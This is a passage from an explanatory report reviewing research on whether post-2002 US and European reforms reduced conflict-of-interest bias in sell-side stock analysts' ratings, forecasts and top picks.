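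Small investors took both affiliated and unaffiliated ratings at face value, though fewer than one in twenty ratings of any kind was negative. They may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes some work, but that can't explain why they trusted the unaffiliated ones. They could also have favoured the 105 of the 382 brokerages in the data that never underwrote anything, but they reacted less to those firms' "buy" ratings than to other firms'.

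Trade size is a rough guide to who is trading. Institutions sometimes split large orders into small ones, though this should make the difference between the groups look smaller rather than create one. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only shares on the New York Stock Exchange, so it leaves out InfoSpace and most of the internet companies at the centre of the scandal.

### Why both findings can hold

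These results conflict less than they seem to, because small investors can be naive even when prices are about right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share is worth $20 and that an affiliated analyst's "buy" leads small investors to bid up to $23 for it. If professionals own plenty of shares, they sell to the small investors until the price is back near $20, so the small investors pay a fair price despite their naivety. If the professionals run out of shares, the price may stick at $22 for a while, and the small investors lose $2 a share to whoever sold to them. Traders can also sell borrowed shares (short selling), but this is costly. Agrawal and Chen note that short sales made up only about 10% of the exchange's volume between 1994 and 2001.

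De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007) found this second outcome. They compared how individuals and institutions had traded on reports that regulators had identified as misleading, and concluded that wealth had moved from individuals to institutions. Regulators pursued the worst cases, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary biased ratings.

Some institutions may also have learned of downgrades early. According to *Getting out early* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007), institutions sold more than usual before a downgrade through the trading desk of the firm whose analyst was about to publish it. They bought no more than usual on days when affiliated analysts upgraded a stock. Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for early trading by large investors across the whole exchange and found hardly any. Both findings could be right if only a firm's favoured clients heard early, since their trades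 would barely show up in the exchange's totals.

Studies disagree about whether conflicted analysts' recommendations were followed by worse returns. Agrawal and Chen found that they were not. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated that an investor who followed affiliated analysts' ratings literally would have trailed the market by 17.8% in a year, against 4.5% for unaffiliated ratings. But shares of companies that have recently raised money tend to do badly whoever recommends them. Among recent issuers alone, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% and following unaffiliated ones 13.8%, while buying all such shares returned 15.8%. The gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts therefore shrank from about 13 points to about two, so most of it was due to the kind of company affiliated analysts cover.

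The rest may come from how each study defined a conflict. Agrawal and Chen measured a firm's overall dependence on banking, whose influence is spread thinly over every stock the firm rates. Michaely and Womack, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar, looked at whether the bank had underwritten the particular company being rated, which creates a more direct temptation. Michaely and Womack's figures also suggest that professionals recognized the conflict but underestimated its effect. The initial price response to underwriters' ratings was 1.7 percentage points weaker, and the gap grew to 18 points within a year.

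Small investors eventually adjusted. After May 2002, they began to sell on "hold" ratings and to buy on the recommendations of brokerages that never underwrote, according to Malmendier and Shanthikumar. Dong later found that small traders' profits rose after the reforms. Newspapers had warned about conflicted analysts for years, so the change may have come from publicity about named people and their emails. The recent crash, which had cost many of these investors a good deal of money, may also have prompted the change.

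### Losses in court

Investors who blamed biased research for their losses did poorly in court. One had won a settlement in 2001, but in *Lentell v. Merrill Lynch* (2005) the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors in 24/7 Real Media and Interliant, two internet companies that Merrill had recommended. US securities law requires investors to show that the deception itself caused their loss. These investors had not shown that the analysts' low opinion of the shares, which Merrill had allegedly hidden, caused the price to fall. Internet stocks had crashed together, mostly well before Spitzer published the emails.

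The price studies could not have been much help to investors suing over an analyst's report. A gap in average returns across hundreds of companies doesn't show how one report affected one stock, and many of the stocks that underwriters recommended in Michaely and Womack's sample went up. Regulators had an easier task because the SEC does not have to prove that any customer lost money.

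## Studies of research before and after the reforms

"Buy" ratings became much rarer after 2000, and "sell" ratings, which had almost disappeared, came back. It is hard to tell how much of this the rules caused, because share prices were collapsing at the time and the largest banks replaced their rating scales partway through the period.

### The fall in "buy" ratings

*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006) covers about 438,000 recommendations on more than 12,000 companies, made by 463 banks and brokerages from January 1996 to June 2003. Buys outnumbered sells by more than 35 to 1 at the peak in mid-2000, and by less than 3 to 1 three years later. The table combines figures from NASD and the NYSE with others from the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004).

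| Date | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% |

The share of buys fell 14 points in the two years before the new rules took effect, 15 points in the next six months and only 3 points in the six months after that. Nearly half the decline therefore came too early for the rules to have caused it directly, though some firms may have acted in anticipation after regulators proposed the rules in February 2002. The share of sells rose only 3 points during two years of falling prices, but 9 points in the second half of 2002.

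Reuven Lehavy, one of the four researchers, thought that the weak economy and falling market probably explained part of the drop in buys, but that Rule 2711 had also played an important role. The timing supports his view of the rule. From September 9, 2002, every report had to show what percentage of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. On September 8, as the banks got ready to publish their percentages, buys fell from 57% to 53% and sells rose from 8% to 11%, the largest one-day change in the whole period. A fall in prices can't have caused the change, because September 8 was a Sunday and the stock market was closed.

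### The crash and the new rating scales

Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained in 1999 that buy ratings outnumbered sell ratings by 8 to 1. But he conceded that the rising market "has something to do with this lopsidedness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Analysts' Rosy Reports Draw SEC Chief's Fire*. If a boom produces buy ratings, a crash should remove some of them even if regulators do nothing.

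Leslie Boni's 2005 working paper on the ten banks in the 2003 Global Settlement shows how closely ratings can follow the market. Boni sorted each bank's recommendations into its strongest, middle and weakest categories. The strongest made up 39.8% of recommendations in 2000, 28.4% in 2002, 31.8% in 2003 and 39% in 2004. The weakest fell from 32.4% in 2002 to 12.8% in 2004. On these figures, the banks became more optimistic after the settlement, the opposite of what regulators wanted.

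Boni's finding conflicts with Barber's less than it seems, because Boni's comparison starts later. By the end of 2002, most of these banks had already responded to the general rules, and share prices were near their lowest. Prices recovered in 2003 and 2004, so analysts had better reasons to recommend shares. Boni also offered innocent explanations, including that analysts may have chosen to cover companies they liked. The GAO noted that Boni had not controlled for differences between analysts or for other influences on ratings.

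Changes in the rating scales are a separate problem. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, examined 256,469 recommendations from July 1995 to December 2003 and looked up when each large firm changed its scale. Eight of the ten settling banks adopted a new one in 2002, four of them on that Sunday in September. Ten of the next 20 largest brokerages did so from 2002 onward. Every new scale had three grades instead of the usual five. Three was the obvious choice because firms now had to sort their ratings into buys, holds and sells for publication.

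Each of the eight banks rated fewer than 2% of its stocks pessimistically the day before it switched rating systems. The next day, the share was roughly 20% or more at seven of them. Over 90% of the stocks in the new bottom grade had been rated hold or better, and over 40% of those in the new middle grade had been buys. According to Institutional Investor, Morgan Stanley went from 64% buys, 36% holds and no sells to 33%, 45% and 22% after it changed its system. Analysts are unlikely to have changed their minds about that many companies at once, so mostly they gave new labels to opinions they already held.

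This relabelling still helped some investors. Many had read a "hold" as a polite "sell", and the new rules barred analysts from using it that way. Madureira found that, after the change, holds from the ten banks no longer pushed prices down, while holds from other firms still did. Small investors, who had taken ratings literally, gained more than professionals, who gained little because they had already been adjusting for what the labels meant.

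But a change of labels doesn't show whether analysts had stopped favouring their banks' clients. It also makes old and new ratings hard to compare, because seven of the eight banks began to rate each stock against its industry instead of against the whole market or no stated benchmark. An analyst who expected every internet share to halve could then honestly rate the least bad of them "outperform", and a saver who took this as advice to buy would lose money even though the rating was unbiased.

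### Clients compared with other companies

Comparing affiliated analysts with others over the same months removes much of the crash's effect. Madureira found that before the rules, having underwritten a company's shares raised a firm's odds of giving it an optimistic new rating by 50%. For example, if other analysts had a 60% chance of issuing a buy rating, an underwriter's analyst would have had about a 69% chance. This effect largely disappeared after the rules.

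Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. Both periods came after the boom had ended, so they did not compare the height of the bubble with its aftermath. They too found that a buy rating no longer depended on whether the analyst's employer had recently underwritten the company's shares.

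However, affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. A company that would have received a "sell" from another firm could still get a "hold" from its own underwriter. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Kadan concluded that the regulations had "partially achieved their goal". That seems fair, because customers deciding whether to buy a new stock were less likely to get a biased "buy", but those who already owned one and needed to know when to sell had less protection.

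Jonathan Clarke and colleagues' *Independents' day?* (2011) covers a longer period, November 2000 to December 2007, and adds a group of independent analysts, whose employers never worked on share offerings or mergers. After the reforms, affiliated analysts issued fewer "strong buys" than before, and fewer than the independents did. The change of rating scales could especially distort this measure, because a bank that moves to three grades may no longer have a "strong buy" rating.

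Even a comparison of affiliated and other analysts can mislead if the banks with the most clients are also the ones that changed their rating scales. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large bank gives buy ratings to 80% of its clients and 70% of other companies, while small firms give them to 70% of the companies they cover. The large bank then adopts a new scale, and its figures drop to 50% and 40%, while the small firms' figure drifts down to 50%. A researcher who compared the bank's ratings of its clients with the small firms' ratings would find that a 10-point gap had vanished, even though the bank still favoured its clients by 10 points.

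Comparing a bank's ratings of clients and non-clients can reveal favourable treatment, and the rating percentages that firms must now publish make this comparison possible. In June 2004 a *BusinessWeek* article cited by NASD and the NYSE reported that the ten top Wall Street firms gave buy ratings to 46% of their banking clients and 40% of other companies. The gap may come from banks choosing good clients, but the raw figures still favoured clients.

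Two other studies also suggest that the influence shrank but did not disappear. Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen (2009) studied recommendations from 1994 to 2005. Before Rule 2711, analysts were more favourable to companies that were raising money and to their employers' underwriting clients. According to the GAO, both tendencies weakened after the rule but persisted.

*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias in Affiliated Analyst Recommendations?* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) compares the United States with countries where the settlement had no direct effect, using analysts whose employers were advising the company on a merger. Share prices had fallen around the world, so if the crash alone had reduced these analysts' extra optimism, the decline should have appeared everywhere. Over the 180 days around a merger announcement, their extra optimism fell significantly more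 in the US than elsewhere, but the evidence for the 90 days before the announcement was mixed. The study is among the better evidence that the American reforms themselves had an effect. Banks with offices in many countries may have applied the same policies in all of them, which would make the American effect look smaller than it was.

### Tests that don't count "buy" ratings

Another way to separate the effect of the reforms from that of the crash is to check whether analysts' recommendations matched their own earnings forecasts. An honest analyst who forecasts high earnings for a cheaply priced company should recommend its stock. Ran Barniv and colleagues (2009) estimated what each stock was worth from analysts' earnings forecasts between January 1993 and May 2005. In the early years, analysts tended to rate stocks more highly when their own forecasts implied the stocks were poor value.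 That relationship weakened after October 2000 and reversed after the analyst rules. Chen and Chen also found that recommendations followed forecasts more closely after Rule 2711.

The earlier improvement followed Regulation FD, which the SEC introduced in October 2000 to stop companies from giving analysts information before the public. Analysts who no longer depended on managers for early news had less reason to flatter them. Regulation FD also came soon after buy ratings peaked, so any comparison of the 1990s with the years after 2002 mixes its effects with those of the analyst rules. Both of these tests also assume that analysts value companies using the researchers' formulas.

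Chen and Palmon (2022), in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News After Regulation FD*, found that analysts had become more even-handed in revising their ratings after good and bad major news, and took this as a sign of less bias. The new rating scales may also have contributed to the change. An analyst who already rates most stocks "buy" has little room to upgrade them when the news is good, and the relabelling of 2002 created that room.

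### Whether the advice became more useful

Less biased advice should be worth more to the people who follow it. Researchers have looked for this improvement by measuring how much share prices move when a rating comes out, how much money an investor would make by following it, and how accurate analysts' earnings forecasts are.

Kadan and colleagues found that after the reforms, prices reacted more to buys, as one would expect once buys were scarcer, and less to holds and sells. Overall, recommendations moved prices less than before. Michael Cliff (2007) compared lead underwriters with firms that did hardly any underwriting from 1992 to 2005, and found instead that the market reacted more strongly to both buys and sells after Rule 2711.

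Three grades carry less information than five, which is one likely reason for the overall decline that Kadan found. Analysts seem to have wanted the finer scale back, because after the settlement they began to mark some buys as "top picks". According to *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, stocks with this label are more likely to be those of banking clients, yet they have greater investment value than ordinary buys. Professional investors could distinguish good top picks from bad ones, but small investors could not. A firm's published percentages of buys, holds and sells don't show which companies get this label.

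*Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts' Research Biases* (Guan, Lu and Wong, 2011) gives the least encouraging answer on usefulness. It compares 1998 to 2001 with 2004 to 2007, leaving out 2002 and 2003, when the rules were changing and the banks were switching rating scales. The sample has 11,021 observations, each covering one analyst in one year.

To allow for differences between companies, Guan and colleagues ranked each recommendation against other analysts' recommendations on the same stock. Before the reforms, analysts at the sanctioned banks were about average in optimism, with 25% of other analysts' ratings more favourable than theirs and 24% less favourable. Afterwards, 28% were more favourable and 21% less, so the sanctioned banks' analysts had become less optimistic than their peers. Analysts at other firms showed no clear change once the researchers allowed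 for differences between those analysts.

Leaving out 2002 and 2003 avoids the confusion of the changeover, but not its lasting effects. The database Guan and colleagues used converts every firm's labels to a common five-grade scale, so a bank with three labels can fill only three of the grades. Some of the sanctioned banks' drop could come from that conversion. Their result is also somewhat fragile. When they kept only analysts who had worked in both periods, which cut the sample by two-thirds, the drop in their main measure was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they allowed for similar behavior among analysts at the same firm. A simpler measure, each analyst's average rating, showed a larger drop, which remained significant under the second check.

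The sanctioned banks' buy recommendations earned less after the reforms, although they should have earned more if the banks had removed their weakest buys. After adjusting for risk, Guan and colleagues calculated that these buys gained about 0.06% a day before the reforms and 0.02% after. The gain at independent research firms also fell, from about 0.045% to 0.02%, so the rules probably didn't cause the decline, but they didn't produce the hoped-for improvement either. However, Chen and Chen found that recommendations were more profitable to follow after Rule 2711. The sell ratings that the reforms encouraged were of little help to investors at first. In 2003 and 2004, the stocks with the most sell ratings rose 36% on average and those with the most buys rose just over 25%, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that NASD and the NYSE cited.

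Barber's group found that, before the rules, stocks upgraded to "buy" by firms that rarely gave that rating beat stocks upgraded by the most generous firms by about half a percentage point a month. An investor who knew each firm's percentage of buy ratings could have profited from this. The difference disappeared after firms had to publish their percentages, perhaps because the generous firms had become stricter.

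The findings on earnings forecasts look contradictory. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, studied nearly 1.6 million forecasts for fiscal years 1996 to 2006. Forecasts exceeded actual earnings by an average of 1.97% of the share price between Regulation FD and the settlement, and by 0.41% after the settlement. Guan and colleagues found no significant change in the optimism of the sanctioned banks' forecasts compared with other firms', but found that the banks' accuracy fell. On a scale where the most accurate analyst scores 100, the banks' average score fell from 62.6 to 58.7, while that of independent research firms rose from 53.1 to 56.1.

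Both findings can be right because they measure different things. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that forecasts improved by similar amounts for all analysts, and a comparison between kinds of firms can't show an improvement they all share. But the similar improvement also weakens the case that removing investment banking pressure caused it, since analysts who never faced that pressure improved too.

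Economic recovery is a competing explanation for the drop in forecast bias. Forecasts look too high when earnings disappoint and about right when earnings recover. In Hovakimian and Saenyasiri's data, 45% of observations between Regulation FD and the settlement concerned companies with falling earnings, compared with 27% afterwards. The drop in bias remained after they adjusted for this and for economic growth. Saenyasiri's dissertation, *Essays on Analyst Behavior*, covers 40 other countries and reports that forecast bias also fell outside the US after the settlement. American rules may have influenced banks abroad, but a worldwide recovery in profits would produce the same pattern.

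### The GAO's tally

Congress asked the GAO in 2010 to examine analysts' conflicts of interest. The GAO's 2012 review covered ten studies of the reforms, including most of those above, and its findings clearly favoured the rules on some questions but not on others.

| Question | Studies | Result after the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Were recommendations less optimistic? | 6 | Yes in 5; Boni found the opposite |
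| Did banking ties influence them less? | 2 | Yes in both |
| Did they fit analysts' own forecasts better? | 2 | Yes in both |
| Were they more profitable to follow? | 3 | Yes in 1, generally not in 2 |
| Did share prices react to them more? | 4 | Yes in 1, the same or less in 3 |
| Did earnings forecasts improve? | 2 | Less inflated in 1, less accurate than other firms' in 1 |

Five out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because the GAO counted Madureira's working paper separately from the article that grew out of it, and several of the researchers used the same database over overlapping years. If the change of scales distorted one result, it probably distorted others. The two studies of banking ties are more persuasive because they examine how analysts treated clients rather than the number of buy ratings. An institutional money manager told the GAO that research had become more independent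 but not necessarily better.

Regulators also told the GAO that the rules were working, citing the small number of enforcement cases and the fact that most problems examiners found were minor. FINRA's examination figures give that claim little support. In 2005 it made 221 routine examinations that covered the analyst rules and found deficiencies in 79 of them, or 36%. In 2010 it made 65 and found deficiencies in 23, or 35%. Firms were breaking the rules about as often as before, mostly in technical ways. When ten banks sent their analysts to impress Toys "R" Us in May 2010, FINRA was examining less than a third as many firms as in 2005.

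## Punished and unpunished banks compared, with the side effects of reform

Every US brokerage firm went through the crash and came under the industry rules, but regulators punished only twelve banks and put them under the Global Settlement's stricter terms. Comparing those twelve with the other firms is the sharpest test of the settlement within the United States, because any extra fall in affiliation bias at the twelve suggests that the settlement reduced it.

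### Twelve banks against the rest

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, compared punished and unpunished banks using analysts' recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They counted analysts as affiliated if their employer had underwritten the company's shares or bonds, or advised it on a merger. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at share offerings, so they would have treated a bank that earned its fees from a company's bonds as disinterested.

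Each recommendation's score is the analyst's rating minus the median rating that all analysts gave the same stock. Suppose the median is 3 (a hold) on a scale where 5 is the most favourable, and an analyst at the company's own bank rates the stock 4. The score is +1. If a crash then makes every analyst drop the rating by one grade, the median falls to 2 and the bank's rating to 3, so the score is still +1. Falling prices alone therefore can't make favouritism seem to disappear. The bias is the gap between affiliated analysts' average score and everyone else's.

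Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were biased at both the sanctioned banks and the others. Afterwards the bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, the top of a range of estimates, Larocque wrote in a summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. At the other banks, affiliated analysts still gave more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts did. Larocque added that the switch from five rating grades to three did not drive the results.

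This helps to explain why Kadan and colleagues found that underwriting ties no longer made a buy rating more likely. Earlier studies gave little evidence on how punished and unpunished banks differed, and an average across all banks can hide the difference. If the twelve banks issued 80% of affiliated ratings (an invented figure), an 81% fall in bias at those banks and no change elsewhere would look like a 65% fall across Wall Street.

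Affiliation bias at the twelve punished banks kept shrinking in the years after the settlement and was gone by the end of 2009. Until then, the remaining bias came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while their replacements showed none. At the unpunished banks, both old and new analysts were biased throughout. The data stop a few months before March 2010, when the court removed several of the settlement's terms, so they can't show whether any bias came back.

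Trading records show the same difference between punished and unpunished banks. *Changes in trading behavior of analyst‐affiliated institutions* (Hwang, 2021) examines investment institutions linked to analysts who covered companies that shareholders had sued. These institutions cut their holdings before their own analysts downgraded the stock, which suggests that someone had tipped them off. After the settlement, the practice diminished at sanctioned institutions but remained strong at the others. Hwang counted shares sold rather than ratings, so a change of rating scale could not have produced this pattern. The sample is unusual, though, because it includes only companies that were sued.

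### Fines, publicity, rules or size

Corwin and colleagues think the settlement raised the expected cost of publishing biased research, the right-hand side of the condition for when shading a claim is worthwhile. They also conclude that the industry rules were largely ineffective at large banks that were not punished.

The difference between the two groups is convincing, but its cause is harder to identify. The twelve punished banks paid penalties, were named in the press, accepted stricter rules and came under outside monitors, all at the same time. No bank got the rules without the penalty, or vice versa, so the comparison measures only the combined effect of all four.

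The twelve punished banks also differed from the others before the reforms. They employed 75% of investment banks' star analysts (those fund managers voted the best) before the reforms and 87% afterwards. Prestige alone can't explain the change in their bias, since they were already prestigious in the 1990s, when they were biased. But a famous bank may react more strongly to a scandal than an obscure one, even if nobody fines it.

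Regulators also did not separate guilty firms from innocent ones exactly. IR Impact's *Missed opportunity* (2003), published for companies' investor relations staff a month after the settlement, dismissed the idea that only the ten banks named so far had misbehaved. If investigators had caught some banks at their worst moment, those banks would probably have improved anyway. This is less of a worry because Corwin and colleagues found strong bias at both groups before the settlement. Agrawal and Chen had also seen no sign that investors distrusted the ten more than other firms.

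In 2006 an old analyst and a new one at the same sanctioned bank worked under the same pay rules and the same chaperones, yet only the old one still favoured clients. Separation therefore didn't immediately end the bias of every analyst. The old analysts may have kept friendships with executives, or may have sincerely liked companies they had recommended for years. Larocque suggests that the banks changed their culture, their training or the kind of person they hired. Any of these changes could have resulted from the rules or from the shock of being punished.

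The comparison shows only that the industry rules, with their routine enforcement, did not remove favouritism at the large banks that had escaped punishment. It does not show that the rules failed everywhere, because the twelve punished banks were under them too, and the rules may have worked there because monitors and prosecutors were watching.

Wu, Wilson and Wu's merger study compared countries instead of banks, which avoided the question of how regulators chose the twelve banks. It used Britain and Australia as controls because their legal systems, accounting and stock markets resemble America's. The study found that favouritism fell further in America, but this result covers the industry rules as well as the settlement, so it can't show which of the two mattered. The study also had relatively few affiliated forecasts outside the US, especially in Britain, partly because about 17% of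 buyers there and in Australia took merger advice from an accounting firm. Britain also adopted its own analyst rules in July 2005, which would make the American effect look smaller than it was.

### One set of rules, thirteen sets of penalties

The British rules came from a European directive on market abuse, and the way Europe adopted it helps to separate the effect of rules from the effect of penalties. Dubois, Frésard and Dumontier, in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest*, studied 261,260 recommendations on companies in thirteen European countries from 1997 to 2007. Every country had to adopt the same provisions, but each set its own penalties and enforced them in its own way. The countries also started on different dates, with Germany beginning in October 2004 and Portugal in March 2006, so a single event or a general market recovery would not line up with every start date.

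| Recommendations | Before the directive | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or strong buy, affiliated brokers | 60% | 51% |
| Buy or strong buy, other brokers | 46% | Almost unchanged |
| Sell or strong sell, affiliated brokers | 7% | 10% |
| Sell or strong sell, other brokers | 18% | Almost unchanged |

The raw gap in optimism between affiliated and other brokers narrowed but did not close. After Dubois and colleagues controlled for other influences on ratings, the gap almost disappeared. The reduction varied by country, from about half in Sweden to more than 100% in Portugal, where affiliated brokers became slightly less optimistic than other brokers.

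Dubois and colleagues then built an index of the fines, prison terms and other penalties that each country attached to the directive. The bias almost disappeared in countries with severe penalties, such as France and Ireland, and fell by around 70% in countries with milder ones, such as those in Scandinavia. It also fell more where financial supervisors had larger budgets and more staff.

These figures support the view that penalties matter, but most of the fall happened even where penalties were mild, in contrast to the unpunished American banks. One reason may be that the directive came after the American scandal, when every European bank had seen the damage an investigation could do. Three of the twelve sanctioned banks (Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank and UBS) were European, so the American settlement may have caused some of the improvement. The sample is also only thirteen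 countries, and those with tough supervisors may have had more watchful investors or newspapers too.

The directive relied heavily on disclosure. Brokers had to reveal banking ties from the past twelve months and publish their proportions of buy, hold and sell ratings every quarter. They also had to report how they controlled conflicts and how analysts' pay depended on banking deals. Unlike the American rules, the directive did not protect individual analysts from their firm's bankers. It is therefore some evidence that disclosure backed by credible penalties can reduce bias at the source, because brokers know that others will see the conflict. It provides little evidence of how readers used the disclosures.

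### A rule that analysts stepped around

The settlement also required each of the twelve banks to set up a committee, without investment bankers, to review rating changes and "material" changes in price targets, before publication where practicable. UBS defined material as 10% or more. Researchers could isolate the effects of this requirement.

*Banks' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production* (Piorkowski, 2022) compared price targets from 2000 to 2002 with those from 2004 to 2006. After the settlement, UBS analysts made noticeably fewer changes of 10% or more, and more changes just under 10%. An analyst who wanted to raise a target from $50 to $56, a 12% rise, could avoid committee review by raising it to $54 and then raising it again later. The total number of revisions at UBS rose. Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers showed the same pattern around 10%, so Piorkowski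 inferred that they had the same threshold. A former senior analyst admitted to sometimes rethinking a target to stay under the limit.

Reviews slowed research without making it visibly more honest. Price-target changes large enough to need a review came out later after earnings announcements than smaller ones, especially when the earnings news was minor. But Piorkowski found little evidence that reviewed targets were less optimistic than unreviewed ones. Targets had become less optimistic at all the sanctioned banks, whether or not they seemed to use a threshold, so something other than the threshold must have caused the improvement. Banks without a threshold may also have reviewed some large changes, which would blur the comparison.

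Outsiders can't easily see how banks applied the other terms. Piorkowski asked the banks about their policies and got no answers, then asked the SEC for the monitors' reports. The SEC refused under an exemption for financial institutions.

### The departure of star analysts

Analysts who could no longer share in banking fees earned less. At one large Wall Street bank, the median analyst's bonus, adjusted for inflation, fell from $940,007 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, while base salaries stayed at roughly $175,000. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) starts from these figures, which come from a study by Groysberg and others, and examines whether the best analysts left.

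Li and colleagues identified the best analysts using *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking, which is based on fund managers' votes. They counted analysts as stars if they had appeared in the ranking that year or in either of the two years before. An average of 5.1% of investment banks' star analysts left brokerage research each year between 1995 and 2001, compared with 11.8% between 2004 and 2007. Departures rose less among other analysts, and this difference remained after Li and colleagues allowed for accuracy, experience and the banks' fee income.

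Many of the departing star analysts went to the *buy side*, meaning hedge funds, private equity firms and other investors, as opposed to the brokerages that sell research to them. The share who did so rose from 24.1% before the reforms (about 26 people in seven years) to 31.1% afterwards (about 47 in four years).

Li and colleagues give two reasons to think star analysts left investment banks because they lost their banking bonuses. First, the share of stars leaving other firms, such as independent research houses, barely changed after the reforms (12.5% before, 12.4% after). Second, stars at the investment banks became more likely to leave if they covered industries that raised a lot of money, a pattern that had not existed before. Among the quarter of these stars whose industries had the most share offerings, 13.4% left each year after the reforms, compared with 9.6% of the quarter whose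 industries had the fewest.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. Only 21 stars left the other firms during the period, and those firms had no stars in the first three years. Without those years, their departure rate fell from 23.3% to 12.4%. Li and colleagues note that industries with many share offerings also tend to have busy trading, which attracts hedge funds. Some of the stars might have left for the buy side under any rules.

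Whether the departures hurt investors depends on what the stars had been contributing. Share prices moved more when a departing star changed a recommendation than when another analyst changed one on the same company. The difference for earnings forecasts was too small to be sure of. Prices can move because an analyst knows something or because many people follow the analyst, so these price moves are better evidence of the stars' influence than of their insight.

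The stars had also been closest to the banking business, and before the reforms their forecasts were slightly more optimistic than those of the average investment-bank analyst. That difference disappeared afterwards. Corwin and colleagues found that bias faded as new analysts replaced old ones, and some of the biased analysts who left were probably the stars whose departure Li and colleagues treat as a loss. If so, part of the brain drain also helped reduce bias, though these two studies don't show how large the overlap was.

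### Research budgets and coverage

Commissioner Uyeda blamed the settlement for a decline in research on smaller companies since 2004. Banks did spend less on research. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) cites an estimate that investment banks cut their research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level, and their number of analysts by 15% to 20%.

In the data that Li and colleagues used, the number of companies covered by investment banks followed a different pattern, falling by almost a third from 6,830 in 1998 to 4,735 in 2003. The decline began at the height of the boom, well before the rules, and ended in the year of the settlement. Coverage then rose gradually until 2007, when the data end. The banks employed about 3,100 analysts in those later years, down from a peak of 3,536 in 2002.

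This counts against Uyeda's account, at least for the first few years, but doesn't refute it. Total coverage can rise while small companies lose their only analyst, and coverage might have recovered faster without the settlement. Li and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the reforms led to thinner and poorer research, but one dates from 2002, too early to have measured much. Lower commission rates were also putting pressure on banks' trading income, which would have squeezed research budgets even without the reforms.

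### Top picks

Top picks replaced the "strong buy", which most large brokerages had dropped along with their five-grade scales. Barclays, for instance, told customers in December 2012 that Penn National Gaming was an analyst's top pick for the coming year. The analyst covered eight companies and already rated five of them a buy.

*Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* studies 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerages from 1999 to 2016. Analysts named five companies top picks in 2000, 49 in 2003, 200 in 2005, and at least 300 in each year from 2011 to 2016. Most came from brokerages that used three rating grades. An analyst can have only one top pick at a time, and brokerages promote the picks at conferences and in the press, usually around the new year. Newspapers and newswires covered 48% of top picks within days, compared with about a quarter of ordinary buy recommendations in the same industry.

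A label this prominent is valuable to a company, and one that had sold shares through the analyst's bank in the previous two years was almost twice as likely to become a top pick as one that hadn't. Yet the picks did well on average, gaining 1.33% a month after adjusting for the kind of stock, compared with 0.51% for the same analysts' other buy recommendations. *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the research, puts the excess return at 17.6% a year.

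The problem was in the quarter of picks that performed worst afterwards. These companies were more likely to be banking clients, and the analysts' own forecasts for them were not notably better than for ordinary buys. Share prices barely moved when analysts announced these picks. Institutions bought fewer of them than usual and more of the good ones, but small investors did not distinguish between the two.

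Sorting picks by their later performance mixes tainted ones with unlucky ones, since an honest analyst's favourite can also do badly. But institutions avoided these stocks when they were recommended, before anyone could know which would be unlucky, which suggests that professionals could already see something wrong with the picks. Sinan Gokkaya, one of the researchers, explained in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* that institutions pay for research and can talk to the analyst directly. Small customers get only the free report.

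After analysts made bad picks, their rating changes moved prices less, and they were more likely to end up at a lower-ranked brokerage. These penalties may discourage biased picks, but they come too late to protect customers who have already bought a stock on a biased recommendation.

### Rivals, future employers and commissions

An analyst who can't safely flatter a client can help it by issuing pessimistic forecasts for its competitors. *Talking Down the Competition* (Nanyang Technological University, 2025) reports on a study of 385,467 annual earnings forecasts that 9,357 analysts made from 1994 to 2018. The analysts' forecasts for their banking clients' competitors were 11.2% more pessimistic than their forecasts for unrelated companies.

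The gap alone doesn't prove bad faith, since an analyst who sincerely believed in a client might also expect its rivals to struggle. But the pattern of pessimism looks more calculated. The pessimism was much stronger when the client was important to the bank. It was also about three times as strong when the competitor's future was hard to predict, which made the competitor's managers less likely to notice a slanted forecast. It was 84.5% weaker at the more reputable banks.

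NTU's summary does not compare the years before and after 2003, so it is unclear whether the reforms shifted bias into this form or analysts had been doing it all along. Either way, it makes affiliation bias harder to measure, because a study that compares clients with other companies may count a client's rival as a neutral benchmark.

Evidence from analysts who cover banks suggests that one form of bias grew after the settlement. Some of the banks they rate have research departments and so might one day hire them. Horton and colleagues used forecasts from 1999 to 2006 to compare how the same analysts forecast for these possible employers and for banks without research departments.

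An analyst who wants to please a bank that will earn $4.00 a share can forecast $4.20 early in the year, to make its prospects look bright, and $3.95 just before the results, so that the bank beats the forecast. Analysts did this more for banks that might hire them than for other banks. Those whose final forecasts for possible employers were pessimistic were also more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

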